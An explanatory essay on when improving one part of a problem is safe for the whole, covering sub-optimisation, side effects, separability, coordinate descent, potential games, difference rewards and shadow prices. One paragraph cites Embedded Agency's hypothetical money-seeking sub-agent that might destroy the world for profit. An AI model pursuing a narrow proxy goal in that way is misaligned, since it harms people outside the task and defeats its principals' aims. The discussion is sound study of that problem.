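# When is it safe to improve one part of a problem on its own?

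## What does it mean to improve one part of a larger problem?

Local improvement means working on one part of a larger problem and judging the result by that part alone. For example, a delivery department might look for the cheapest way to ship its goods, or a householder might seal the gaps around a window to lower the heating bill. Whether the larger outcome also improves is an old question that several fields have reached separately. Economists study it in firms and governments, and artificial intelligence researchers study it in machines given a narrow objective in a broad environment.

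By the early 1950s, people working in operations research, the use of scientific method to choose between ways of running things, called improving one part of a larger problem "sub-optimisation". Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, warned that calculating with the wrong criteria means answering the wrong questions. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, defined sub-optimisation as choice from a fairly narrow list of options by an administrative level below the highest. He thought it was unavoidable, because top management cannot compare every option at once, but hazardous, because a department can become more efficient by its own test while the firm makes less money.

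McKean's running example is a firm that delivers machine parts to its customers. If the delivery department picks the method that costs it least, it may overlook that a fleet of trucks would give the production side more freedom in siting new plants, and that moving some loads to trucks leaves other departments sending their goods in part-filled railway wagons. McKean advised judging the part by the test that top executives would apply if they had to examine the problem themselves. That advice is sound when such a test exists and someone is able to apply it. The choice is harder when the agent, meaning whoever or whatever is making it, has only the narrower test.

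### Direct effects and side effects

The part, x, consists of the variables the agent is working on. The rest, y, is everything else that matters to the outcome. The agent judges the part alone by a local score, f(x). The whole value, V(x, y), is the value of the total outcome, which depends on both the part and the rest. The agent sees f rise and wants to know whether V has risen too.

Suppose that the rest responds to the part, so that y depends on x. For a small change in x, the chain rule of calculus gives

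dV/dx = V_x + V_y · y′(x)

V_x is the rate at which the whole value changes with x while y stays where it is. This is the direct effect. The other term covers the side effect, a change in the rest that an action aimed at the part brings about: y′(x) is how fast the rest moves when the agent moves x, and V_y is how much each unit of that movement is worth. For a larger step, from x₀ to x₁, the same split holds exactly:

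V(x₁, y₁) − V(x₀, y₀) = [V(x₁, y₀) − V(x₀, y₀)] + [V(x₁, y₁) − V(x₁, y₀)]

The opening bracket changes the part with the rest frozen, and the closing one lets the rest catch up.

The side effect is zero if the rest of the problem does not respond to the change, or if its response does not affect the value of the whole. The local score does not show whether either condition holds. Even the direct effect can depend on the state of the rest, unless the value of the whole is separable, meaning that the options for the part rank in the same order whatever state the rest is in.

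The forum post *Changes to an optimised thing make it worse* proposes that any unplanned effect of a change to something already optimised will do harm. The formula supports a weaker version. If someone has already set y to its best value for the present x, and y could have moved either way, then V_y is zero. A small change in y then does almost no harm, while a large one usually does some. If nobody has tuned y, a side effect may well help. For example, McKean's delivery trucks could carry the firm's advertising, and the gain would appear in another department's accounts.

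### The draughty house

Suppose that sealing the draughts in a house saves 100 a year on heating. The local score rises by 100, and so does the whole value if nothing else changes. But sealing also keeps moist air indoors, which can cause damp. If the damp costs 30 a year, the whole value rises by 70, but if it costs 300, the whole value falls by 200. The heating bill falls by the same amount in both cases, so the householder can't tell from the bill alone whether the whole value rose or fell.

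The saving of 100 is a realistic order of magnitude. The Energy Saving Trust's *Draught proofing*, an advice page for British households, puts the saving from sealing windows, floors and doors at around £55 a year in Great Britain. It also warns that sealing a home that is already fairly airtight may worsen the air inside, so the side effect of sealing depends on how airtight the house was to begin with.

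The bad case is realistic. *Health effects of home energy efficiency interventions in England* (Hamilton, Milner and colleagues, 2015) modelled a national programme of insulation, double glazing, new boilers and draught proofing, and estimated its effects on health over 50 years under different assumptions about ventilation. It measured these effects in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by health.

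| Ventilation added with the retrofit | Heating energy per home (MWh a year; 22.9 before) | Life years per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fans and vents in line with building regulations | 16.6 | +2,241 |
| Only in homes with known mould or poor ventilation | 15.7 | −539 |
| None | 15.6 | −728 |

A planner who went by heating energy alone would have ranked the most harmful version first.

These figures come from a model and depend on the assumption that particles from cooking are as toxic as particles from outdoor air. When Hamilton and colleagues assumed instead that indoor particles do no harm, the loss shrank from 539 to 161. Much of the gain of 2,241 in the best case also comes from new fans removing pollution that was present before any sealing, so that figure overstates the benefit of sealing. The direction of the finding seems more reliable than its size. *A Systematic Review of Associations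 between Energy Use, Fuel Poverty, Energy Efficiency Improvements and Health* (2022) likewise concludes that tight, insulated buildings without mechanical ventilation can impair health, and that installing ventilation can solve many of the problems.

### Direct control

A householder with a tube of sealant has direct control because she sets the variables of the part herself. An agent that pays, orders or persuades other people to do the work chooses an incentive instead, and x is whatever those people then do.

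Great Britain's Energy Company Obligation shows how much can go wrong at this step. Under this scheme, the government requires energy suppliers to fund insulation and similar work in homes until they reach a set level of savings on energy bills. According to the National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025), the government set suppliers no specific requirements for the quality of the work, beyond checking that installers were on an approved register. Officials later commissioned audits of 758 projects and extrapolated from them. They estimated that about 22,000 to 23,000 homes, or 98% of those with external wall insulation, had major faults that needed repair. Many of the faults risked letting in water and causing mould. In the worst known case, repairing the damp and rot cost over £250,000.

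This damp has a different cause from the damp in the model of Hamilton and colleagues. In the model, installers seal the house properly, and the air goes stale because the house is tighter. Under the Obligation, many installers did the job badly, so the government never got the x it asked for. Direct control prevents that kind of failure but not the side effects. Even when the agent has set x exactly as it meant to, how the rest will respond is still an open question.

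An agent can also give up direct control without involving another person. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes an agent that wants to save the world and needs money to do it. The agent can keep its larger aim in view if it raises the money itself, but if it creates a sub-agent that cares only about money, the sub-agent may suggest plans that look like ordinary money-making but would destroy the world to make more money.

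### Selection and control

How much a side effect matters also depends on whether the agent can undo its action. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) makes a useful distinction here, although its "control" is unrelated to direct control. A selection process tries many candidates, evaluates each, and keeps the best. The quality of a candidate does not depend on which ones came before it, and only the final output counts. A control process follows a single path through the world. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only once, and each turn affects both how well it does and which turns it can still make. *Control vs Selection*, a later forum post, describes how selection could perform the missile's task, using an imaginary device that carries its owner to any point in space and back, so that she can visit places until she finds the target.

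A selector tests every candidate x against the same starting y, the state of the rest of the problem. An architect with a good building simulation can try fifty ways of sealing a house, and damp in the rejected designs harms nobody. A controller, however, acts on a y that its earlier actions have already changed. If a householder seals her house and a joist rots, removing the sealant does not restore the joist, and she has to choose her next step in a house with a weak floor. For a controller, the harm from a side effect therefore includes its effects on every later choice, and may be much greater than the immediate damage.

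Selection gives this protection only if each candidate is judged on its whole value. An architect whose simulation computes heating but leaves out moisture will pick the most airtight of the fifty designs, and a builder will build it. Demski makes a related point about searches that run inside controllers. A chess program considers many moves and plays one, and its search can do no better than its model of the game allows. Adding candidates does not help with something the model omits. In the architect's case it probably makes the result worse, since the most airtight of five hundred designs is likely to be damper than the most airtight of fifty.

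Demski describes selection and control as two loose clusters, without formally defining them, and ends by saying he is probably still somewhat confused about the distinction. One of his borderline cases is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. The task looks like selection because her pulls do not change the machines, but Demski counts it as control because she wins or loses real money on each pull. For side effects, what seems to matter in practice is whether a trial changes the world, and many real tasks fall somewhere in between.

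### Neighbouring problems

Local improvement is easy to confuse with other problems that need different remedies, such as getting stuck at a *local optimum*. A search is stuck there when its current option beats all the nearby alternatives but a better one lies further off. "Local" here means close by in the space of options, whereas a local score is local because it covers only the part. For example, a householder is stuck if she keeps comparing brands of foam strip when a new boiler would save her more. She misses out on a gain, but as long as she accepts only changes that raise V, she never ends up worse off than when she started. A bad side effect does leave her worse off, even though the step that caused it looked like progress.

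*Goodhart's law* is the maxim that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, lists familiar examples of such measures, including test scores for education and step counts for health. McKean illustrated the use of a wrong measure with a joke about a motorcycle policeman who judged a chase by how fast he was closing on the car in front. When the driver suddenly accelerated away, the policeman concluded that his own motorcycle had stopped and got off to see what was wrong.

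In the draughty house the measure is accurate, because the household really does save 100 on heating. We can tell a poor measure from a side effect by asking what would happen if the rest of the problem, y, stayed fixed. If V would fall as f rises even with y fixed, f is a poor measure of what the part contributes. If V would rise with y fixed and falls only once y responds, the problem is a side effect, and measuring heating more accurately will not fix it. The two faults overlap, because anyone who treats f as a stand-in for V has in a broad sense chosen a wrong measure. McKean discussed both as problems of choosing criteria.

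*Externalities* are side effects that fall on other people. McKean, following Hitch, compared a department that overlooks costs elsewhere in its firm to a factory that burns soft coal and leaves its neighbours with larger laundry bills, and possibly larger doctors' bills. The comparison is apt, but some side effects fall on the person who causes them. The householder who seals her windows breathes the damp air herself. She has every reason to care about the 300 but may still lose it because she did not foresee the loss. Making people bear the costs they cause would not help her, because she already bears them.

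### Two senses of "safe"

A local improvement is safe in the strict sense if it raises the local score without lowering the whole value, and safe in a looser sense if it lowers the whole value by no more than a known bound. Suppose sealing the house saves the householder 100 a year on heating. If she knows that damp can never cost her more than 80 a year, sealing is safe in the strict sense. If she knows only that damp can never cost more than 120, sealing is safe in the looser sense, with a bound of 20. If she knows no limit on the cost of damp, sealing is not safe in either sense, however much she saves on heating. Both senses compare the result with a baseline, here the unsealed house, and a different baseline could give a different answer.

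Both senses have exact counterparts in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Engineers often have a working policy and records of how it performed, and want a new policy that is no worse. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) gives a method that is safe in the strict sense. For each candidate policy, the method finds the smallest improvement over the old policy across all models of the world consistent with what the engineers know, then picks the policy for which that improvement is largest. The old policy is one of the candidates, and its improvement over itself is zero in every model, so the chosen policy's smallest improvement is at least zero. The new policy is therefore guaranteed to be no worse than the old one, as long as the true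 world is among the models.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar fallback to language models that generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Its rule switches from one answer to several only when a lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero. This "no-harm guarantee" applies to large samples, so some risk remains with limited data.

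The looser sense is common in this field. The allowance appears as an "admissible performance loss" in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and as a slack parameter in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which notes that improvement is then not certain. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, review an algorithm that departs from the old policy only for actions that occur more than N times in the records of a given situation. With probability 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the old by at most

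(4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ) )

V_max is the largest possible value, γ is the weight on future reward relative to present reward, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions. Because N is under a square root, halving the possible loss takes four times the data. Even in a toy problem with 10 situations, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, keeping the loss below a tenth of V_max takes about 4.6 million examples of each action in each situation. Scholl and colleagues tested bounds of this kind on benchmarks and also found that they need huge amounts of data to be useful. They also showed that a published safety proof for a related family of algorithms relied on an assumption that does not hold in general, so engineers who relied on the proof had no known bound.

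## When does improving a part always improve the whole?

If an agent knows enough about how the part and the rest combine, it doesn't need the huge data sets that safe policy improvement requires. For some forms of the whole value, V, raising the local score, f, never lowers V, and the agent can establish this before it acts.

### When the same score works in every state of the rest

Suppose that the part affects the whole value only through the local score:

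V(x, y) = F(f(x), y)

Here F combines the local score with the state of the rest, and it never falls as f rises. Suppose also that the choice of x neither moves y nor limits the values that y can take. Then any change from x₀ to x₁ that raises the local score is safe in the strict sense:

1. Since y is the same before and after, V changes by F(f(x₁), y) − F(f(x₀), y).
2. Since f(x₁) is greater than f(x₀) and F never falls as f rises, this difference is zero or more.

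The difference is zero where F is flat. A household that pays a fixed monthly charge for heat neither saves nor loses money by using less. The draughty house meets the condition on F but fails the condition on y, because sealing it changes the amount of damp.

Bergstrom proves in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* that every separable whole value has this form. He constructs the local score by holding the rest fixed in any one state and scoring each option by the whole value it produces there. An engineer who knows that a problem is separable can therefore compare designs on one test bench and rely on the ranking elsewhere.

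Bergstrom illustrates a problem that is not separable with a commuter choosing between a car and a bicycle. With ten gallons of petrol a week, she prefers the car. With no petrol, she presumably prefers the bicycle. If she ranked the two when she had ten gallons and kept that ranking as her local score, she would pick the car even in a week without petrol.

*Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) traces the idea to Leontief's *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships* (1947) and to Sono, who conceived it independently. For smooth functions, the test uses the marginal value of one variable inside the part, x₁, divided by the marginal value of another, x₂. The part is separable only if this ratio does not change with y for any such pair. V = x₁x₂y passes, because the ratio is x₂/x₁, while V = x₁ + x₂y fails,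 because the ratio is 1/y. Decision analysts, who help people set out difficult choices formally, call the same condition preferential independence, as in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives.

Strotz and Gorman took up the idea in the 1950s to explain how a consumer can divide her income into budgets and then spend each one without thinking about the others. Blackorby and colleagues report Gorman's later result that she can spend every budget optimally, knowing only its size and the prices of the goods it covers, if and only if each group of goods is separable from the rest. The result does not determine how large each budget should be. Money spent on clothes can't be spent on food, so the right size for the clothing budget depends on what else the money could buy.

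Separability can also hold in only one direction. A car maker might rank engines in the same order whichever tyres the car has, while the best tyres depend on the engine's power. The engine department can then work to a fixed local score, but the tyre department cannot.

### When the size of the gain is also independent

Separability settles which option is better but not by how much. If V = F(f(x), y), the same rise in f may be worth a lot in one state of the rest and almost nothing in another, so a manager can safely tell a department what to improve and still not know how much to spend on it. Additive separability is a stronger condition that removes this difficulty:

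V(x, y) = v₁(x) + v₂(y)

Changing x₀ to x₁ now adds v₁(x₁) − v₁(x₀) to the whole value, whatever y is. With three parts, a manager can compare an hour's work on one part with an hour's work on another without looking at the third. The third part matters only because it may use up some of the hours.

Additive separability is demanding. According to Bergstrom, Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959) seems to contain the first satisfactorily general account of when preferences can be additive. If at least three parts matter, every group of parts must be separable from all the others. Two parts need a different test, because each can be separable from the other even when no additive form exists. Bergstrom gives the example of a person whose preferences over what her relatives consume are additive. Her willingness to trade bananas for George against bananas for Hazel cannot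 depend on how happy Isobel is.

Even when preferences pass Debreu's test, the size of a gain from improving one part may depend on the other parts. Suppose the whole is worth (1 + x)(1 + y) pounds, a function Bergstrom uses. Its logarithm, ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), is additive and ranks outcomes in the same order. But raising x from 0 to 1 is worth £1 if y is 0 and £10 if y is 9. An agent that can buy this improvement for £5 should buy it only in the second case. The logarithm rises by 0.69 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

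This is an easy mistake to make. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points to published applications that justify an additive value function by preferential independence alone, without the further assumptions about strength of preference. An analyst needs those assumptions to say how much effort each part deserves, but not to rank complete outcomes.

### Improving the parts in turn

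Few real problems are separable, but an agent may not need separability if it can judge each step by its effect on the value of the whole. It can cycle through the parts repeatedly, improving one at a time while holding the others fixed. Optimisation theorists call this coordinate descent, or block coordinate descent when each part contains several variables. They usually minimise a function, so lower values are better in the examples that follow.

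The cost x² + y² + xy − 3x − 3y is not separable, because the best x is (3 − y)/2, which depends on y. An agent that starts with y = 0 and optimizes one variable at a time sets x to 1.5, then y to 0.75, then x to 1.125, then y to about 0.94. These values are approaching (1, 1), where the cost is lowest. Each step is safe because the agent can always leave the variable where it was, so no step can raise the cost. In general, though, this does not guarantee that a series of safe steps ends at the best outcome.

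If a cost function is smooth and convex, meaning bowl-shaped and without kinks, then any point where no change to a single variable lowers the cost is a minimum. At such a point, the slope along every variable is zero. Because the function is smooth, its slope in any other direction is a weighted sum of those slopes, so it is also zero. A convex function is at its minimum wherever it is level in every direction.

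Kinks break this argument. The cost |x + y| + 3|x − y| is convex and has its minimum, 0, at (0, 0). At (1, 1) the cost is 2, and an agent that controls one variable at a time can do nothing about it:

| Move from (1, 1) | \|x + y\| | 3\|x − y\| | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| x to 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| x to 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Both to 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Larger moves do not help, because changing one variable by any amount d lowers |x + y| by at most d and raises 3|x − y| by 3d. The agent is therefore stuck at (1, 1), as it would be at any other point where x equals y. At (1, 1), lowering either variable alone raises the cost at a rate of 2. On a smooth surface, lowering both together would then raise the cost at a rate of 4. Here it lowers the cost at a rate of 2, because x and y stay equal and 3|x − y| stays at zero.

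Tseng (2001), in *Convergence of a Block Coordinate Descent Method for Nondifferentiable Minimization*, gives a condition under which kinks do no harm. The cost must have the form

f₀(x₁, …, x_N) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_N(x_N)

where f₀ is smooth and may link the parts in any way, while each of the other terms depends on one part only. In other words, the kinks have to be separable. The slope in any direction is then at least the sum of the slopes along the separate parts, so if no single part offers a way down, no combination does either. Tseng also needs some technical conditions, for example that the agent keeps returning to every part. If the cost is convex as well, the process closes in on the minimum.

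The function |x| + 3|y| + (x − y)² meets Tseng's condition. From (1, 1), where its value is 4, the agent reaches the minimum in three moves, lowering x to 0.5, then y to 0, then x to 0. Statisticians rely on the same structure when they fit a model by least squares and add a penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient, since each penalty involves only one coefficient.

Dividing the problem differently can also help. If u = x + y and v = x − y, the stubborn cost above becomes |u| + 3|v|, which is additive. An agent that controls u and v can get from (x, y) = (1, 1) to the minimum in one move by setting u to 0. But changing u while keeping v fixed requires changing x and y by the same amount, so an agent that directly controls only one of them can't do it.

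Without convexity, even smooth problems can trap the agent. Tseng discusses this function of three variables:

½x₁² + ½x₂² + ½x₃² + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂

At (0, 0, 0) the cost is 0, and changing only one or two of the variables cannot lower it. Moving all three to (1, 1, −1) lowers it to −1.5. An agent that checked every pair of parts would still miss this improvement. Tseng also cites an example by Powell in which the process cycles forever and never approaches a point where the cost is level.

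Razaviyayn, Hong and Luo (2012), in *A Unified Convergence Analysis of Block Successive Minimization Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization*, note that the usual guarantees require the agent to solve each step exactly and each step to have a single best answer, which is often unrealistic. One of their remedies is to replace the true cost at each step with a simpler function that is never below it and equals it at the current point. Lowering this upper bound cannot raise the true cost, because the new cost is at most the new bound, the new bound is at most the old one, and the old bound equals the old cost. An agent can therefore act safely if it has a reliable upper limit on the harm that is exact at the current point, even if it doesn't know exactly how its action will affect the whole.

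### One agent for each part

Often a different agent controls each part and judges its moves by its own payoff. Game theorists ask whether such agents ever stop changing their choices. *Potential Games* (Monderer and Shapley, 1996) identifies an important class of cases. A game is a potential game if there is a single function P of everyone's choices such that, whenever one player changes her choice and the others keep theirs, her payoff changes by exactly as much as P does.

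In a potential game with finitely many players and choices, players who improve their own payoffs one at a time must eventually stop. Each improving move raises the mover's payoff and therefore raises P, so the players can never return to a combination of choices they have left. Since there are only finitely many combinations, they must eventually reach one where no player can gain by changing her choice alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

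A finite number of steps can still be very large. Thirty players with two options each have over a billion combinations of choices, and the argument shows only that they will not visit any of them twice. Outside potential games, the process may never end. Suppose one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. Whoever is dissatisfied switches, which makes the other dissatisfied, so they keep switching forever. In *Dynamics in near potential games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo describe the classes of games in which simple adjustment reaches equilibrium as special and restrictive.

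The more serious limitation is that P may not be the whole value, as McKean's example of a factory that burns soft coal shows. Suppose two neighbouring factories can each save 30 a day by switching to soft coal, but when either one switches, its smoke costs each factory 20 a day.

| Who burns soft coal | Factory A | Factory B | Whole value | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | +10 | −20 | −10 | 10 |
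| Both | −10 | −10 | −20 | 20 |

Each switch raises the payoff of the factory that makes it by 10 and raises P by 10, but lowers the value of the whole by 10. The process ends, as the theorem requires, but both factories are worse off than when they started. Drivers choosing routes through a road network also play a potential game, and in Braess's paradox they can settle on slower routes after a new road opens.

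Giving every agent the whole value as its payoff makes P equal to V, so no improving move can do harm, but the group can still get stuck at a poor outcome. Suppose two departments each choose between an old and a new file format. The firm earns 1 if both use the old format, 10 if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. If both start with the old format, a department that switches alone lowers the firm's earnings from 1 to 0, so neither switches. This is the same trap as at (1, 1), but with two agents instead of one. The theory puts no limit on how much value the group can miss, because neither department would switch alone even if the new format earned the firm 10,000.

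### Rewards that follow the whole value

Rewarding every agent with the whole value makes it hard, in practice, for agents in a large group to learn their own effects by trial and error. Suppose there are a hundred factories, each one that burns soft coal lowers the whole value by 10, and ninety-nine of them choose at random whether to burn it. Their choices typically move the total by about 50 either way, so the remaining factory will struggle to detect its own effect of 10.

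Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, developed a payoff that removes much of this noise and keeps the link to the whole. Researchers now call it a difference reward. For agent i it is

Dᵢ = V(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − V(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where aᵢ is the agent's own action, a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, and cᵢ is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. The subtracted term is the value of the world in which the agent had taken the default while everyone else acted as they did. Wolpert and Tumer called one version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

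The agent's own action does not appear in the subtracted term, so when the agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, Dᵢ and V change by the same amount. The whole value V is therefore a potential for the game, and any move that raises an agent's own reward also raises V. In the example of the hundred factories, with clean fuel as the default, a factory's reward is −10 for burning soft coal and 0 for not burning it. The choices of the other ninety-nine cancel out, so the factory can learn which fuel to use by trying each once. When the effects of different agents interact, the others' choices cancel only partly, but Dᵢ and V still change by the same amount.

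To calculate Dᵢ, whoever sets the rewards must know the value of the whole and work out what it would have been if agent i had behaved differently, which usually takes a model of the system. The calculation is sometimes simpler, because anything agent i cannot influence appears in both terms and cancels out. The guarantee also assumes that the other agents keep their actions fixed while agent i changes its own. Any response from them is a side effect that the reward at the moment of the change does not include.

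Difference rewards don't help a group that is stuck at a bad outcome. Subtracting a term that an agent cannot affect doesn't change how the agent ranks its options, so the two departments with the old file format would still refuse to switch.

### When every candidate is harmless

Everything up to this point has depended on the link between the agent's score and the whole value. An agent can do without that link if nothing it might choose could do harm. In symbols, if X is the set of candidates and y(x) is the state of the rest after the agent chooses x, the condition is

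V(x, y(x)) ≥ V(x₀, y₀) for every x in X

Then the agent may choose a useless candidate but never a harmful one, however crude its local score is. If every candidate lowers V by at most some known amount, the choice is safe in the looser sense.

*When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of fitting a straight line to data. Each candidate is just a slope and an intercept, so statisticians are rightly confident that a program searching for the best line will return a line and do nothing else. The post suggests that it would probably even be fine to invite the public to submit lines, since one honest participant who submits the best line is enough. It contrasts this with a government that pays for dead cobras. People can breed cobras to collect the money, so some of the things they might do for it make the cobra problem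 worse.

The example is convincing as long as nobody acts on the line. If a hospital uses the line to set drug doses, some slopes would injure patients, so the set of candidates is no longer harmless, even though it contains the same lines. Whether a candidate can do harm depends on y(x), which includes what people do with the result. The condition is therefore harder to meet than it seems from looking at the candidates alone.

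It is also rarely possible to prove it. A proof needs a precise account of harm and a model of how the rest responds to every member of the set, including unexamined ones. StrivingForLegibility thinks such a theorem should be possible for lines of best fit but knows it is impossible for recurrent neural networks, which feed their own output back in as input and can implement arbitrary programs. The theorem would be false for a set that broad, because a set that includes every program includes harmful ones. An engineer might still prove something about one particular network or a much narrower set.

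A related idea is to limit what an optimiser can act on. In *Domain-limited optimization*, the research group Dovetail speculates that developers could build very powerful optimisers safely if those optimisers worked only along a limited part of the space of possible states. Dovetail hopes that systems theory can make this notion precise. But as with the householder's sealant, limiting what an optimiser sets does not by itself limit how the rest responds. The householder could come closer to the condition by choosing only from measures that a surveyor has judged unable to cause damp in her house, though she would be relying on the surveyor's judgement rather than a proof.

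## Can prices stand in for the rest of the system?

Even when the value of the whole is just the sum of the parts' scores, the parts can interfere with each other if they use the same resource. An agent that knows the right price for that resource can work on one part without studying the rest.

### Two dishes in one oven

Two cooks share an oven that is free for 8 hours. The first cook's dish scores 12a − a² if it bakes for a hours, and the second's scores 8b − b² if it bakes for b hours. If the first cook thinks only of her own dish, she takes 6 hours, where her score peaks at 36. That leaves 2 hours for the second cook, who scores 12, so the total is 48.

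Now suppose that each cook pays λ points per oven hour and maximises the score minus the payment.

1. The first cook maximises 12a − a² − λa, so she takes 6 − λ/2 hours.
2. The second cook maximises 8b − b² − λb, so he takes 4 − λ/2 hours.
3. Together they take 10 − λ hours, which fits the oven when λ = 2.

At a price of 2, the first cook takes 5 hours and scores 35, and the second takes 3 hours and scores 15, for a total of 50. If the first cook then took a sixth hour, she would gain 1 and the second cook would lose 3.

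No other plan beats 50. After paying 2 points per hour, the first cook can get at most 35 − 10 = 25, and the second at most 15 − 6 = 9. Any plan's total is therefore at most 34 plus 2 points for each hour it uses. With 8 hours available, that is at most 34 + 16 = 50.

The price of 2 is a shadow price, the total value lost elsewhere when the part uses one more unit of a shared resource. Mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier. It replaces the side-effect term in the chain rule, V_y · y′(x). An extra hour for the first dish takes an hour from the second, so y′ is −1. At b = 3, the second dish's score rises at a rate of 2 per hour, so V_y is 2. V_y isn't zero, even though the second cook is using his 3 hours as well as he can, because he would use more time if the oven were not full.

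### Finding the price

A coordinator can find the price without knowing either recipe. She announces a price, each cook replies with the hours he or she would take, and she adjusts the price. Tibshirani, in *Dual Decomposition*, gives the rule: raise the price of an over-used resource, lower the price of an under-used one, and never let a price go below zero. Suppose the coordinator starts at zero and changes the price by half of the excess each time:

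| Round | Price | First dish (hours) | Second dish (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 3.25 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 5.125 | 3.125 | 8.25 |

The excess halves every round, and the price approaches 2. If she instead changed the price by twice the excess, it would alternate between 0 and 4 forever.

In every round of the table, the cooks ask for more hours than the oven has. Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008) point out in *Notes on Decomposition Methods* that plans from intermediate rounds generally break the shared limit, and describe a way to repair them. In round 2, the coordinator can cut half an hour from each dish, which gives 5 and 3 hours and a total score of 50. She also knows that no plan can score more than 50.5, the sum of the cooks' net scores at that round's price plus the price of all 8 hours. She could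 stop there, knowing that her plan is within half a point of the best.

Boyd and colleagues contrast this method with primal decomposition, in which the coordinator allocates the oven hours herself. She asks each cook what a little more time would be worth and moves time towards whoever values it more. Every plan along the way fits within the oven's available hours. This matters for a controller, which has to use the oven while it searches, but not for a selector, which can find the price on paper first.

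The same method works for many parts and many resources. Patriksson (2006) surveys problems in which separate convex costs share one limit, and reports that the most common techniques search for the multiplier. In a network example by Boyd, each link has its own price per unit of traffic, and each sender compares the value of sending more with the sum of the prices along its route.

### A price for every interaction

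Parts can also share a setting, such as the oven temperature when the two dishes bake together. Suppose one dish does best at 180 degrees and the other at 200, and each loses points equal to the square of the number of degrees it is off. Boyd and colleagues handle a shared variable by giving each part its own copy and putting a price on the difference between the copies. Here the right price is 20 points per degree, so each degree of temperature a cook chooses adds 20 points to the first cook's score or takes 20 from the second's. Both cooks then choose 190 degrees.

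If an interaction between parts has no price, decisions based on prices don't account for it. In the 8-hour example, suppose the second dish is fish, and its smell takes 2 points off the first dish for every hour the fish bakes. At 2 points per oven hour, the cooks still take 5 and 3 hours, but the total is now 44. If the second cook also paid 2 points an hour for the smell, the price of oven time would settle at 1, the hours would be 5.5 and 2.5, and the total would be 44.5. The mistake doesn't show up in the market for oven hours, because demand matches supply in both cases.

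### How large a change can a price judge?

A price is exact only for a very small change, because it rises as the hours become scarcer. Suppose a third cook offers a tart that needs one hour and scores 2.2. At a price of 2 per hour, the tart looks worth baking. But the other two dishes can score at most 47.5 in the remaining 7 hours, so baking it would lower the total from 50 to 49.7.

Taking d hours away from the two dishes loses 2d + d²/2 points, for any d up to 6. The price accounts for only 2d, so it understates the loss by d²/2. That error is only 0.005 points for six minutes but 8 points for four hours.

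The scores in this example are concave, meaning that each extra hour adds less than the one before, so any error in using the going price makes a change look better than it is. A new use of the oven that adds fewer points than its oven time is worth at that price is certain to lower the total, while one that adds at least as many may still lower it. Similarly, a cook who frees up two hours seems to add 4 points, but the other dishes can gain only 2 points from them. An agent that knows how fast the price rises can bound the error, which makes a step that adds at least as much as its price safe in the looser sense.

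### When no price works

Concave scores also make it possible to find a price at all. If the scores are concave, the curve of the best attainable total against the supply of hours bends downwards, so a straight line can touch it from above at each point. The slope of that line is the shadow price. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* proves the equivalent result for minimising costs, where the curve bends upwards and the line touches it from below.

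Indivisible items break this argument. Suppose the 8 hours can go to a roast, which needs 5 hours and scores 20, or a casserole, which needs 8 hours and scores 28. A half-baked dish scores nothing. The best plan is to bake the casserole alone, but no price leads to it:

| Price per hour | Dishes worth baking | Hours wanted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | Both | 13 | Does not fit |
| Between 3.5 and 4 | Roast | 5 | 20 |
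| Above 4 | Neither | 0 | 0 |

The roast earns 4 points an hour and the casserole 3.5, so any hourly price high enough to rule out the roast also rules out the casserole. The lowest upper limit that any price can set on the total is 30.5 points, 2.5 above the true best. Mathematicians call this difference a duality gap. The limit equals the value of a whole roast plus three-eighths of a casserole, a plan nobody can carry out.

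Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, argued that multipliers remain useful in such cases. He called them "fail-safe" because they may not find a solution, but any solution they do find is a true one. The roast, for example, is the best possible use of the 5 hours it takes, but not of the 8 hours available. One of the *Letters to the Editor* (1965) in *Operations Research* disputed the claim, arguing that in some simple nonconvex problems there seems to be no way to combine the answers at different prices into even a reasonable approximation. The two positions seem compatible, since Everett did not guarantee that there is a price that leads to a plan using the supply one actually has.

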